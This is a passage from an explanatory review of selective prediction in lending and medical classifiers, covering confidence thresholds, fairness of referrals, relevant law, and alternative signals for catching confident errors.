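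AUCross has the higher AUC, but the confidence threshold has the higher accuracy, which matters more to a lender worried about confident errors. GiveMe has 37,500 test cases, of which about 2,500 are defaulters. The confidence threshold leaves about 600 of those defaulters in the automatic stream and makes about 570 errors there, while AUCross leaves about 1,900 and makes about 1,700 errors. The confidence threshold sends most of the defaulters to an underwriter, as a cautious lender would want. The two AUC figures also describe different sets of borrowers, so the gap between them is partly due to how hard the remaining cases are to rank.

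AUCross suits a lender that uses the score to rank or price loans and does not act on a label at p = 0.5. But such a lender should look carefully at the top of the ranking. In the example with 10,000 loans, the system keeps the 1,705 riskiest-looking applicants, and there are only 700 defaulters in total. If it refused all 1,705 automatically, at least 1,005 of those refusals would be wrong. (A method called Neyman-Pearson classification with indecisions, which researchers have tried on credit-card defaults, limits wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals separately.)

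On CSDS1, 9.6% of the predictions that passed the confidence threshold were wrong, and 9.7% of the borrowers in that group defaulted. Labelling all of them "will repay" would have been almost as accurate. The same holds for GiveMe and CSDS2, so abstention lowered the error rate on these three datasets mainly by removing risky borrowers.

Even a calibrated model makes some confident errors, so these do not prove overconfidence. Pugnana and Ruggieri report accuracy and AUC but do not compare predicted probabilities with default rates, so their results cannot show whether these errors reflect overconfidence.

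### Thresholds on later loans

For LendingClub and the three CSDS datasets, Pugnana and Ruggieri trained on earlier loans and tested on later ones. This is a mild test of distribution shift, because the CSDS data span 15 to 25 months and the comparison does not isolate a recession or any other economic shock.

Even so, the thresholds missed their target coverage on some datasets. With the confidence threshold, the classifiers should have answered 75% of cases, but they answered 65% on CSDS2, 68% on CSDS1 and 85% on LendingClub, all of which were split by date. They answered 76% on CSDS3, which was also split by date, and 76% and 75% on GiveMe and UCICredit, which were split randomly into training and test data. With a validation set of several thousand loans, a ten-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance, so the distribution of scores had probably changed over time in the three datasets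 that missed the target.

A lender that had planned to review 25% of the CSDS2 applications would have had to review 35%, or about 4,400 of 12,533 instead of 3,100. On LendingClub, only 15% would have been referred, fewer than planned, which the lender could easily have mistaken for good news. A change in the referral rate is a useful early sign of shift because it can be measured without knowing outcomes, but it does not show whether the accepted predictions have become less accurate.

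More elaborate methods did not prevent this. SelectiveNet, a neural network, learns to classify and abstain at the same time, while Self-Adaptive Training adds "abstain" as an extra class. On LendingClub, Self-Adaptive Training classified only 7% of cases at every coverage setting from 75% to 99%, and it was wrong on about a quarter of those. Roughly a quarter of the accepted borrowers defaulted, so predicting that everyone would repay would again have done as well. On GiveMe at the 75% setting, SelectiveNet was 97.1% accurate, compared with 98.0% for LightGBM with a plain confidence threshold.

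*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* makes a broader comparison of 18 methods on 44 image and tabular datasets. No method was clearly best overall, and the best choice depended on what the user wanted from abstention. The loan results give a lender with tabular data little reason to start with anything more complicated than a threshold on a good tree-based model.

At least one system for lenders uses the AUC method in practice. Pugnana's doctoral thesis, *Topics in Selective Prediction*, describes Leasing Score Prediction, a credit-scoring system for the leasing industry that shows staff an uncertainty rating with each score. If the ratings follow the published method, they depend only on where the score falls, so a confident error would be rated as having low uncertainty.

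### Who gets referred

People with short or patchy credit histories are harder to score, and they are more common in some groups than in others. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unequal Uncertainty* that historical discrimination and thin data make predictions more uncertain for some groups. A lender that uses a single uncertainty threshold then refers more of their applications to loan officers. These applicants wait longer, and their results depend more on which officer reviews the file. Two people who are equally likely to repay can go through different procedures because the model was trained on fewer borrowers like one of them. The argument is based on earlier research and a hypothetical lending model, and the paper reports no new experiment.

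Some of this extra uncertainty may come from miscalibration, which the lender can fix. Suppose a group has a true default risk of 5% but the model estimates 30%. Their confidence score is 0.70 when it should be 0.95, so a threshold of 0.9 refers all of them needlessly. Recalibrating the model for that group would return them to the automatic stream. Overconfidence leads to too few referrals.

Being referred less often can also hurt a group when the automatic answers it gets are wrongly negative. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) measured this on US census data, where the task was to predict whether a person had a high income. Withholding the least confident 20% of predictions raised one classifier's accuracy from 78% to 83%. But among people who had high incomes, the share labelled "low income" fell for white men and rose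 for the other groups. The gap between white men and Black women reached 40 percentage points, wider than without abstention. In lending, the equivalent error would be refusing a creditworthy applicant.

Abstention can raise the error rate within one group, just as it can raise the overall rate. Suppose the model labels 100 high earners from one group, 40 correctly and 60 wrongly, and most of the correct labels have p just above 0.5. If abstention removes 30 of the correct labels and 20 of the wrong ones, 10 correct and 40 wrong remain, and the error rate rises from 60% to 80%. These high earners were the members of the group most likely to receive a favourable automatic decision, but abstention sends 30 of their 40 favourable decisions to review.

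Lenders and colleagues built a classifier that also refers confident predictions to a person when they look unfair. It searches for groups that get unfavourable labels far more often than others who match them on traits such as job and age. For a person in such a group, it compares the 10 most similar people in the favoured group with the 10 most similar people outside it. If the share with favourable outcomes differs by more than 30 percentage points, the prediction counts as unfair. The classifier gives the reason when it refers a confident prediction on these grounds. On the census data, this halved the largest gap to about 20 points, with an accuracy of 80%.

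This makes the system one of the few designs in which high confidence does not exempt a case from review. Lenders have two reasons for caution. When a prediction is both unfair and uncertain, the system reverses it without consulting anyone, on the assumption that it was probably wrong. The comparison also relies on past outcomes of similar people, and a lender has no outcomes for the kinds of applicants it has always refused.

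Abstention can also narrow the accuracy gaps between groups. Kaiser, Kern and Rügamer (2022), in *Uncertainty-aware predictive modeling for fair data-driven decisions*, used German employment records to predict which job seekers would stay unemployed for more than a year. When the model labelled everyone, its predictions were least accurate for women without German citizenship. As it referred more people, the gaps in accuracy shrank, although referral rates differed between groups. A lender therefore has to check how abstention affects its own groups, and it should count wrongful refusals separately because overall accuracy can hide them.

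### Withholding the prediction or flagging it

When an application is uncertain, the loan officer can judge it without seeing the model's prediction or can see the prediction with a warning. Sargeant and colleagues call the first arrangement selective abstention and the second selective friction. In their version of friction, a yellow flag appears beside the prediction, and the officer has had training in what it means. They measure uncertainty by entropy:

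H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 1 at p = 0.5 and 0 when the model is certain. With two outcomes, it falls as the model's confidence, max(p, 1 − p), rises, so any entropy threshold flags the same cases as some confidence threshold. An applicant with p = 2% has an entropy of 0.14 and normally gets no flag, even if the true risk is 20%.

The best argument for unaided judgment is that the officer can gather more information. Pugnana points out that a banker who is unsure can ask for further financial documents or consult an expert. This matters most for an applicant with a thin credit file, where a payslip or rental record may settle a question that the model could not. An officer who has not seen the model's prediction also cannot simply copy it.

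The argument against referring uncertain applications to a loan officer is that the model's predictions for them still contain information. Suppose the model is right on 60% of 1,000 uncertain applications, so it makes 400 errors. An officer who works from the same file and is right 55% of the time makes 450. If the officer also gets bank statements and is right 75% of the time, the errors fall to 250. Without new information, a referral may only make the decision slower and less consistent.

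Sargeant and colleagues doubt that human overrides help. They cite research by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, which found that most decision-makers who overruled an algorithm did no better than chance, while a small minority outperformed the algorithm. Sargeant and colleagues present this as evidence about lenders, but the study was of judges deciding on bail. Bail hearings and loan reviews differ in the time, records and incentives involved, so the finding is only a reason for caution about loan officers.

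Among the risks of flags, Sargeant and colleagues worry most about an officer refusing an applicant whom the model flagged but rated a good risk. The officer may know something relevant, or may be acting on prejudice or on unease about the flag. The lender cannot easily tell which, because there is no loan whose repayment it can observe. When an officer overrules the model to approve a loan, the lender eventually learns who was right. It will therefore learn much more from its records about these approvals than about refusals that overrule the model, unless it requires written reasons and has someone else review a sample of the refusals.

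### What the law adds to the cost of a referral

A referral can create legal duties as well as take up an underwriter's time. In the US mortgage programme described earlier, HUD requires an underwriter to review every application that its scorecard rates "Refer", so a lender cannot shorten the queue by approving some of those cases without review.

In the UK, the Equality Act 2010 restricts rules that look neutral but put a protected group at a particular disadvantage. Sargeant and colleagues argue that an uncertainty threshold is such a rule if it refers one ethnic group, for example, much more often than others. The lender would then have to show that the threshold is a proportionate way of reducing errors, with evidence that referral does reduce them and an explanation of why recalibration, separate thresholds for each group or a simple flag would not have been enough. They think a flag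 is easier to defend than a withheld prediction because everyone stays in the same process, but a flag that leads officers to refuse more people from one group could also fail this test.

Data protection law affects the cases that the system decides alone. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing when they have legal or similarly serious effects, with three exceptions. In a case involving the credit-information company Dun & Bradstreet, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people are entitled to an explanation of such a decision that is complete enough for them to check its accuracy. The EU's AI Act adds requirements for accuracy, robustness and human oversight in high-risk systems such as credit scoring, but these have yet to take effect. Lenders et al. note that the Act says little about how the oversight should work.

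The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the UK's version of the GDPR. It lets lenders make most credit decisions automatically, provided applicants can get information about the decision, put their case, ask for a person to intervene and contest the result. These rights apply only if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in the decision. Sargeant and colleagues warn that this gives lenders an incentive to add a reviewer who approves whatever the model outputs.

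That incentive matters particularly for confident errors, because an applicant whom the model has confidently refused gets no referral or flag. A right to contest may be the only way to get a person to look at the file. If a nominal reviewer is enough to take the decision outside these rules, the applicant loses that right, and the lender loses one of its few chances to discover that the refusal was wrong.

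## Tests on patient data

Patient data can reveal confident errors that don't appear in loan data, because hospitals treat patients whatever a model predicts, and the patients' records usually show who had the disease. Researchers can therefore count both the sick patients a model classified as healthy with high confidence and the healthy patients it classified as sick with high confidence.

### Twenty-five conditions in intensive care

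Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, trained models to predict which of 25 conditions intensive-care patients had, including stroke, pneumonia and high blood pressure. They used records from MIMIC-IV, the collection used in the earlier triage example, and chest X-rays of the same patients. One model used only the records, another used only the X-rays, and three others (MedFuse, DrFuse and MeTra) combined the two in different ways. Each model gives a separate probability for every condition, so it can abstain on pneumonia and still make a prediction about stroke.

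The researchers scored abstention by removing patients step by step, starting with those with the highest entropy, and computing the AUC for the remaining patients at each step. The "selective AUC" is the area under the resulting curve, which is roughly the average AUC over all levels of coverage. It should be higher than the ordinary AUC if abstention removes the patients who are hardest to rank. They did the same with the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), which depends more on how many of the patients ranked as high-risk have the condition. The table gives averages over the 25 conditions.

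| Model | AUC | Selective AUC | AUPRC | Selective AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records only | 0.681 | 0.625 | 0.371 | 0.292 |
| X-rays only | 0.654 | 0.643 | 0.350 | 0.342 |
| MedFuse | 0.739 | 0.705 | 0.449 | 0.396 |
| DrFuse | 0.726 | 0.677 | 0.418 | 0.352 |
| MeTra | 0.707 | 0.661 | 0.399 | 0.333 |

Abstention lowered both measures for every model. MedFuse, which combines sources, lost less AUC on average than the records-only model (0.034 versus 0.056) and had the highest average selective AUC of the five models. These averages don't support Lechuga López and colleagues' claim that combining sources substantially degrades selective prediction.

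MedFuse's results also differed between common and rare conditions, which the averages don't show. Nine conditions each affected at least 23% of the training cases, and MedFuse's selective AUC was higher than its ordinary AUC for all nine. It was lower for 15 of the 16 rarer conditions. Stroke, at 8% of training cases, had one of the largest drops, from 0.856 to 0.560, which is barely better than chance.

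When a condition is rare, a confidence threshold withholds the cases with the highest predicted risk first, as it did with the GiveMe loans. The stroke patients who remain have low predicted risk, so the model can hardly rank them above patients without stroke.

Here too, the AUC can fall without the automatic labels becoming less accurate. The result is still concerning for the remaining stroke patients, because the model remains confident about them but can barely distinguish them from the other patients.

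### Miscalibration by class

Lechuga López and colleagues attribute the failure to class-dependent miscalibration, meaning that the model's probabilities are much further off for patients who have a condition than for those who don't. They measure this with the expected calibration error, which is the gap between average confidence and accuracy, averaged over bins of predictions with similar confidence. For MedFuse, the error was 2.1 percentage points over all patients. When they computed it separately for each group, it was 49.2 points for patients with the condition and 8.9 points for those without.

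The researchers argue that the model confidently labels many patients with a rare condition as healthy, so the threshold keeps these wrong predictions and withholds more useful ones that the model was unsure about. As evidence, they found that in all three models that combined sources, conditions with a larger calibration error among sick patients tended to have a lower selective AUC.

The confident misses are real, but the error among sick patients is weak evidence of miscalibration. A model is calibrated if, among all patients given a certain risk, that percentage have the condition. Looking only at the sick patients makes even accurate predictions seem too low. If 63 of 1,000 patients have a condition and a model gives everyone a risk of 6.3%, the model is calibrated, but its error is 93.7 percentage points among the sick patients and 6.3 among the rest. MedFuse's errors for upper respiratory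 disease, which affected 6.3% of training cases, were similar, at 92.1 and 5.5 points.

The check is more exact for heart attacks. A prediction's error is its distance from 100% for heart-attack patients and from 0% for healthy ones. If the average predicted risk equals the true rate, the errors in the two groups add up to the same total. Healthy patients outnumbered heart-attack patients by 10.7 to 1 in the training data, so the average error for a heart-attack patient should be 10.7 times as large. MedFuse's average errors were 86.9 and 8.05 points, a ratio of 10.8, so a calibrated model would have produced nearly the same imbalance.

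Rarity could therefore explain both the large errors among sick patients and the drop in selective AUC. Lechuga López and colleagues name class imbalance as a likely major cause and say that their experiments do not establish how combining sources would cause miscalibration. The distinction matters to a hospital because recalibration can correct predicted risks that are too low but cannot separate patients who have the same predicted risk. A hospital can find out which problem it has by comparing predicted and actual rates among patients the model rates as low-risk for one condition.

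### Giving rare cases more weight

The same study tested a fix that gave errors on patients with rare conditions more weight during training. In MedFuse, this reduced calibration error among sick patients from 49.2 to 8.4 points. Selective AUC rose from 0.705 to 0.764, and selective AUPRC from 0.396 to 0.532. DrFuse and MeTra each gained about 0.04 in selective AUC.

Lechuga López and colleagues call the gains small, dependent on the condition and rarely statistically significant. On average, though, MedFuse's gain was larger than its earlier loss from abstention, and its selective AUC for stroke rose from 0.560 to 0.872. The results varied widely, so the figure for any single condition is uncertain.

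Reweighting probably helped by changing which patients receive uncertain predictions. For example, counting each stroke patient 11.5 times in training, to offset a prevalence of 8%, multiplies the predicted odds by about 11.5, so a true risk of 1% becomes 10%, 8% becomes 50%, and 50% becomes 92%. The system then withholds predictions for patients of average risk and keeps those for patients at both ends. The accepted group again includes patients who clearly look sick, which makes it easier to rank by risk.

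Reweighting introduces a new kind of confident error. A patient with an even chance of stroke now gets the label "stroke" with a confidence of 0.92, although half of such labels are wrong. MedFuse's calibration error over all patients rose from 2.1 to 4.9 points. A hospital that wants to display these probabilities would have to recalibrate them. If the system still ranked patients by max(p, 1 − p), a correction that undid the shift would also restore the original ranking. The hospital could avoid this by using the reweighted score to decide when to abstain and showing staff the corrected probability.

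Temperature scaling left MedFuse's selective AUC at 0.705, as expected, because it cannot change the order of predictions when there are only two outcomes. Group-aware priors, which steer training towards models that also work for small groups, raised the selective AUC to 0.729 but increased the overall calibration error to 8.3 points.

### Errors above the threshold

Abstention can send a radiologist mostly misclassified scans and still miss most of a model's errors. Alshamlan (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification*, used 1,000 brain scans to test a model trained on both images and text. The system withheld a prediction if its confidence was below 0.6 or its entropy was above 1. It withheld 18 predictions, of which 12 were wrong, but issued the model's other 22 errors without any warning. Selective risk, the error rate among issued predictions,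 was 2.2%, compared with 3.4% when no predictions were withheld.

Most of those 22 errors remained because so few cases were referred. With 18 referrals, even a perfect ranking could have caught only 18 errors, leaving 16. A looser threshold might have caught more, but Alshamlan did not keep the individual probabilities, so nobody can check whether the model's confidence in the remaining errors was just above the threshold or close to certainty. There is also no record of which data were used to choose the thresholds, so the thresholds may work less well on new scans.

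Ramachandran (2026), in *SigmaMedStat*, reports how confident a model's errors were. The model uses the last 60 seconds of signals from an intensive-care monitor to classify its alarm as genuine or false. It was wrong about 117 of 498 alarms, and in 85 of those cases it gave the wrong answer more than 80% confidence. The study did not test abstention, but withholding predictions below 80% confidence would have caught at most 32 of the 117 errors. Even if all 381 correct predictions had been accepted, 18% of the accepted predictions would have been wrong.

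That error rate alone does not prove overconfidence, since calibrated predictions just above the threshold should be wrong almost 20% of the time. But 85 errors are consistent with calibration only if at least 340 of the 381 correct predictions also had a confidence above 0.8, and the paper does not report how many did.

The model also dismissed 65 of the 158 genuine alarms (41%). It was 99.35% confident that one of these, an alarm for asystole, in which the heart stops beating, was false. According to Ramachandran, a disconnected sensor can produce the same flat line as a stopped heart. Someone who looks at the patient can tell the two apart, but an uncertainty alert won't prompt anyone to look when the model's confidence is high. The data include only 12 genuine asystole alarms, too few to estimate how often the model confidently dismisses one.

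### Higher accuracy with missed disease

Accuracy among the accepted cases can look reassuring while the model misses many sick patients. Sensitivity is the share of sick patients whom the model labels correctly, and specificity is the same share for healthy ones. Accuracy is their average, weighted by prevalence:

accuracy = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × specificity

Kiani Kalejahi, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested abstention on images from inside the digestive tract in *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*. They trained five networks on 837 images of one pixel size and tested the average of the networks' predictions on 5,909 images of other sizes. Keeping the most confident 25% of predictions raised accuracy from 0.683 to 0.852. Specificity among those cases was 0.985, but sensitivity was only 0.611.

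The approximate counts below are calculated from these rates. The paper gives two different sensitivities for the full test set, 0.417 and 0.461. The table uses 0.417, which is consistent with the reported accuracy.

| | All 5,909 images | Most confident 1,477 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68.3% | 85.2% |
| Abnormal images | 2,470 | 525 |
| Abnormal images labelled normal | 1,440 | 204 |
| Normal images labelled abnormal | 430 | 14 |
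| Share of "normal" labels that are wrong | 32% | 18% |

Abstention removed most of the missed abnormalities from the automatic stream, but more than nine in ten of the remaining errors were misses. Confident labels of "normal" were wrong nearly one time in five, although Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues conclude that abstention reliably identifies confident normal cases. The high specificity shows only that the model rarely labelled a normal image abnormal, but an endoscopist who sees a confident "normal" label needs to know how often it is right.

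If the share of abnormal images among those accepted fell to 5%, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, accuracy would rise to 96.6%, but the model would still miss 39% of the abnormal images.

Sensitivity can fall as accuracy rises. Suppose a model finds 30 of 80 sick patients in a group of 1,000 and raises 10 false alarms, for an accuracy of 94%. It then withholds its 100 least confident predictions, which include 25 of the sick patients it had found, 15 it had missed and 8 of the false alarms. Among the remaining 900 patients, accuracy rises to 95.9%, but the model finds only 5 of the 40 who are sick, so sensitivity drops from 37.5% to 12.5%. A hospital can guard against this by setting separate error limits for sick and healthy patients.

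Accuracy can be a poor measure of performance even without abstention. A second classifier in Alshamlan's study graded brain tumours with 74% accuracy but recognised only 19 of 212 images of low-grade tumours. Calling every tumour high-grade would have been 79% accurate.

Changing the image size also weakened the link between confidence and correctness. When Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues split the images randomly into training and test sets, average entropy was 0.509 for wrong predictions and 0.095 for correct ones. With the new image sizes, the averages were 0.406 and 0.290, so wrong predictions became more confident and correct ones less confident. This fits the wider gap to a perfect ranking that Rabanser and Papernot saw on tissue images from a new hospital.

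Temperature scaling with T of about 3 reduced the calibration error from 17.2 to about 4 points. However, the same images stayed in the top quarter by confidence, so the system would have issued the same 204 misses.

Image size may not be the only cause of these results. The random split left far more images for training, and pixel size may be linked to the part of the body, the disease or the equipment.

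### Better ranking with worse calibration

A hospital that chooses between models by calibration may pick the one whose confidence is less useful for deciding when to abstain. In *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, Albzour and Lam (2026) compared a single network with an average of two networks on 917 images of cervical cells. They measured how well confidence ranked the predictions by the area under the risk–coverage curve, which is roughly the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better.

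| | Single network | Average of two |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 2.5 points | 3.4 points |
| Area under the risk–coverage curve | 0.0045 | 0.0022 |
| Coverage before the first error | 18.3% | 72.8% |
| Total errors | 31 | 25 |
| Abnormal images missed | 10 | 14 |

The averaged model was worse calibrated, but its confidence scores separated errors from correct predictions much better. If one network gives a wrong answer 99% confidence and the other gives it 61%, the average is 80%, so the error now ranks below correct predictions made with 90% confidence. Averaging also lowers confidence in correct answers whenever the two networks' confidence differs. Both networks were underconfident before calibration, and averaging the calibrated versions may have reintroduced underconfidence.

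With the averaged model, a clinic could have accepted the 668 most confident predictions without an error and sent the other 249 images, including all 25 that the model misclassified, to a specialist. That is the best result for abstention in any of these studies. But where the first error appears depends on a single image, so it could be very different in another sample. The area under the curve is more dependable, and the averaged model did better on it in each of the five parts of the data that Albzour and Lam tested separately.

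The averaged model ranked images better by confidence, but it missed four more abnormalities than the single network when labelling every image. The area under the risk–coverage curve weights missed abnormalities and false alarms equally, so the averaged model's fewer false alarms improve its score as much as fewer misses would. A screening programme that considers a miss much worse than a false alarm may prefer the single network at high coverage, but the averaged model is clearly better if specialists can review the least confident quarter of images.

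### Prevalence, shift and sample size

The five studies differ in several ways at once, so their error rates cannot rank the methods.

| Data | Sample | Share with the condition | Predictions per case | Shift tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care conditions | 7,841 training cases | 6% to 45% | 25 | no |
| Brain-tumour scans | 1,000 test images | – | 1 | no |
| Monitor alarms | 498 recordings | 32% genuine | 1 | no |
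| Endoscopy | 5,909 test images | about 42% | 1 | image size |
| Pap smears | 917 images | 74% | 1 | no |

Prevalence has the clearest effect, because the intensive-care study compares common and rare conditions using the same models and hospital. Its results suggest that the success at 72.8% coverage on Pap smear images may not carry over to screening programmes, because three-quarters of those images are abnormal, while most screening samples are normal.

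Only the endoscopy study tested shift directly. With a random split, the most confident quarter of predictions contained no errors, but with new image sizes, 15% of that quarter were wrong. A hospital that validated its threshold only on images like those in the training data would have expected almost perfect results.

Referral and error rates per patient also depend on how many predictions the model makes for each patient. If a model independently withholds 10% of its predictions on each of 25 conditions, about 93% of patients are referred for at least one condition. If 2% of accepted predictions are wrong, again independently, about 40% of patients with 25 accepted predictions have at least one confident error. Related conditions tend to occur together, so real figures would differ, but a low error rate per prediction can still affect many patients.

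Small samples also make perfect scores unreliable. Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues tested images of the larynx and found no errors in the most confident quarter of 73 patients, or about 18 people. A model with a true error rate of 15% would make no errors on a group that size about 5% of the time. The brain-tumour, endoscopy and Pap smear results are all based on counts of images, and several images of one patient provide less evidence than the same number from different patients.

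### What past records cannot show about care

All of these results come from stored data, and none of the studies measured what clinicians did with the withheld cases. Selective risk excludes those cases, which in effect assumes that referral resolves them. In the brain-tumour study, the 12 withheld scans that the model misclassified would have gone to a radiologist, who might have corrected all of the errors or only some.

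The missing comparison could reverse the conclusion of the endoscopy study. If specialists are wrong on 10% of images, they would make about 591 errors reading all 5,909 alone. With the system, they would make about 443 errors on the 4,432 withheld images, and the model would add about 218 on the rest, for a total of 661. Automation reduces errors only if specialists would be wrong on more than 14.8% of the images the model accepts. Their error rate on these images may be much lower, since the model tends to be confident about obvious cases such as severe inflammation of the oesophagus.

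Stored data also cannot show how much harm a confident miss causes. An endoscopist may notice a polyp during the examination whatever the software labels it, and a nurse may see that a patient has collapsed even though the system dismissed the alarm. But a confident "normal" may also lead someone to look less carefully. To measure either effect, researchers have to watch clinicians work with and without the system.

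## Signals that can catch what confidence misses

In the 10,000-case example, no confidence threshold sends reviewers any of the 300 overconfident cases, because those cases have some of the highest scores. Finding them requires a second signal, a warning score computed from something other than the classifier's stated probability. In *Know When to Abstain*, Heng and Soh (2025) prove that confidence alone gives the best ranking of cases when each confidence score equals the true chance that the label is right, so a second signal can help only where the score differs from that chance.

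### Disagreement among models

A lender can train five models on different samples of the same loans and compare their predictions. Suppose all five give applicant A a 4% probability of default, but give applicant B 0.5%, 0.5%, 1%, 1% and 17%. The average is 4% for both applicants, so the averaged model gives them the same confidence score, 0.96. Only the spread of the five predictions shows that B's estimate depends heavily on which sample the lender used for training.

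Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, turn this kind of uncertainty into a rule for abstaining. They compare the trained model with an ideal one that knows the true relationship between record and outcome. The extra loss from not having the ideal model is called regret, and the system abstains when the expected regret exceeds the cost of a referral. Errors that even the ideal model would make do not count. If every error costs 1, the expected regret is:

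expected regret = average of max(p, 1 − p) over the models − max(p̄, 1 − p̄)

Here p̄ is the average of p over the models. For applicant B the two terms are equal, so the expected regret is zero and the system accepts the prediction. If the fifth model had given 90% instead of 17%, p̄ would be 18.6% and the expected regret would be 0.16. With two classes, the expected regret is zero whenever all the models predict the same label, even if that label is wrong. Franc and Paplham tested their rule only on simulated regression data, where it gave the lowest regret for every size of training set.

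A rule based on the spread itself would flag applicant B, but the usual measure of spread, the variance, shrinks when p is near 0% or 100%. If the average p is 1%, the variance cannot exceed about 0.01 however much the models disagree. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, correct for this by dividing the variance for each class k by twice its average probability μₖ:

Cₖ = Var(pₖ) / (2μₖ)

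Applicant B's variance is 0.0053, so C is 0.066 for default and 0.003 for repayment. The sum of the two scores approximates mutual information, a standard measure of disagreement. With two classes, the variance is the same for both, so using the default score just gives disagreement more weight when the predicted risk is low, which is where a lender or hospital would look for confident misses.

Toure and Stephens tested the score on 39,970 retinal photographs from three public collections, graded for diabetic eye disease. They classified each test image 30 times with a network whose weights vary at random. Their main safety measure was how often, among the images it kept, the system labelled an image safe when the patient needed treatment. They report that ranking by C for the grades needing treatment reduced selective risk by 34.7% compared with mutual information and by 56.2% compared with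 variance.

These gains were measured on images. The formula is also an approximation that can fail when one model differs sharply from the rest. Toure and Stephens provide a check for this and advise caution when its value exceeds 0.3. For applicant B, the value is about 0.65. They also found that the quality of the set of models mattered at least as much as the choice of measure.

### Distance from familiar cases

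Distance from the training data can flag the kind of unfamiliar value that made the logistic regression more confident in the earlier example. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here x is the list of features for a case and μ is their average among the reference cases. Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. With two features a and b, measured in standard deviations from their averages and with correlation ρ, the formula becomes:

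D² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose a is income, b is the size of the loan, and their correlation is 0.8. Applicant C is two standard deviations above average on both, so D² is 4.4 and D is 2.1. Applicant D has an income two standard deviations below average and wants a loan two standard deviations above average, so D² is 40 and D is 6.3. The two applicants' incomes are equally far from average, and so are their loans, but a low income with a large loan is much rarer than a high income with a large loan.

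Distance alone does not show whether a prediction is wrong. Heng and Soh therefore compare how common a record is among correct predictions with how common it is among wrong ones, using the likelihood ratio p_c(x)/p_w(x). By a classical result, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a threshold on this ratio accepts the fewest wrong predictions among all rules that withhold the same share of correct ones. If both groups follow normal distributions, the cases rank in the same order by:

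s(x) = D_w² − D_c²

D_w is the distance from past wrong predictions and D_c the distance from past correct ones.

Suppose the lender's past errors centre on applicants like C, with the same spread and correlation as its correct predictions. For C, s is 0 − 4.4 = −4.4, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 0.11. If 95% of all predictions are right, the odds that C's prediction is right fall from 19:1 to about 2:1, a 67% chance. For D, s is 44.4 − 40 = 4.4, and the chance is 99.4%. D is the more unusual applicant, but the prediction for D is more likely to be right, perhaps because D is an obvious refusal. However, D is so far from both groups that the 99.4% depends almost entirely on the assumption that both are normally distributed.

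Heng and Soh tested these scores on ordinary and altered photographs, using CLIP, a network that matches images with descriptions. The average selective risk over all levels of coverage was 8.4% with ordinary confidence, 11.3% with Mahalanobis distance and 6.5% with its likelihood-ratio version. Combining a similar ratio with the margin between the network's two highest raw outputs reduced the risk to 5.0%.

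Most of that improvement would not carry over to a two-class model, such as one for default or sepsis, because the margin alone achieved 5.7%, and with two classes it ranks cases exactly as confidence does. Gains were very small on Amazon product reviews, where the best combination reduced the average risk under distribution shift from 13.9% to 13.6%. The study did not include loan or hospital records. To use the ratio, a lender needs enough known errors to estimate p_w.

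### Confident errors in cough detection

Solkhan, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *SECURE-AI*, compared several signals on the errors of an existing neural network that labels recordings as "cough" or "not cough". Their main data were 24,322 recordings, 22% of them coughs, from Coswara, a public collection made on many devices. They used half to set parameters and the other 12,161 for testing. With a cut-off of 0.7 on the probability of a cough, the network classified 78.2% of the test recordings correctly, but only 50.6% of its "cough" labels were right.

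The researchers first tried Monte Carlo dropout, which imitates an ensemble by switching off random parts of one network on each pass. They averaged the probabilities from 20 passes and withheld the half of the recordings with the highest entropy. Accuracy fell from 78.2% on all the recordings to 60.4% on the remaining half, which means the withheld half was 96% accurate. The system would have sent about 240 errors to a person and kept about 2,400. On ESC-50, a cleaner collection with few coughs, the same procedure lowered accuracy from 97.2% to 95.3%.

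The entropy of an average depends only on the average, so this result shows a failure of confidence more than of disagreement. Disagreement would not have helped either, because the passes agreed closely whether the prediction was right or wrong. The cut-off of 0.7 may partly explain this result. About four in five errors were false coughs, which needed a p of at least 0.7, while correct "not cough" labels could have a p near 0.5, where entropy is highest.

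Solkhan and colleagues found that confidence did work after temperature scaling and a change of cut-off, with accuracy at half coverage more than 11 points above the baseline. Temperature scaling cannot reorder two-class predictions, so something else must explain the gain. One possible explanation is the new cut-off, which equals about 0.8 on the original scale and so produces fewer "cough" labels.

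Distance in the network's internal features worked better on the false coughs that remained. The researchers used correctly detected coughs from the first half of the data as the reference. Among test recordings labelled "cough", the average distance was 44.7 for real coughs and 63.4 for false ones. A false cough was farther away than a real one in 86% of random pairs. The table shows the effect of dropping the most distant detections while keeping 90% of the real coughs.

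| | Before | After dropping distant detections |
|---|---|---|
| Real coughs detected | 1,899 | 1,709 |
| False coughs | 1,269 | 440 |
| Coughs missed | 805 | 995 |
| Share of "cough" labels that are right | 59.9% | 79.5% |

The system avoids 829 false coughs but loses 190 real ones. One reviewer listened to 186 false coughs and classed 61% as speech, mostly people saying letters or counting. The network mislabelled these recordings as coughs with little sign of uncertainty, but they were far from the reference. Distance also helped with missed coughs, since recordings labelled "not cough" were more likely to be coughs if they were close to the reference.

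The researchers chose the threshold behind the table using the test labels, so a working system may not achieve the same result. A threshold chosen on the first half of the data detected 71% of coughs there but only 21% in the test half. Solkhan and colleagues explain that this drop occurred because they had measured the first-half coughs against a reference fitted to those same coughs. They also conclude that such thresholds do not transfer between datasets, but they tested this one on two halves of a single dataset.

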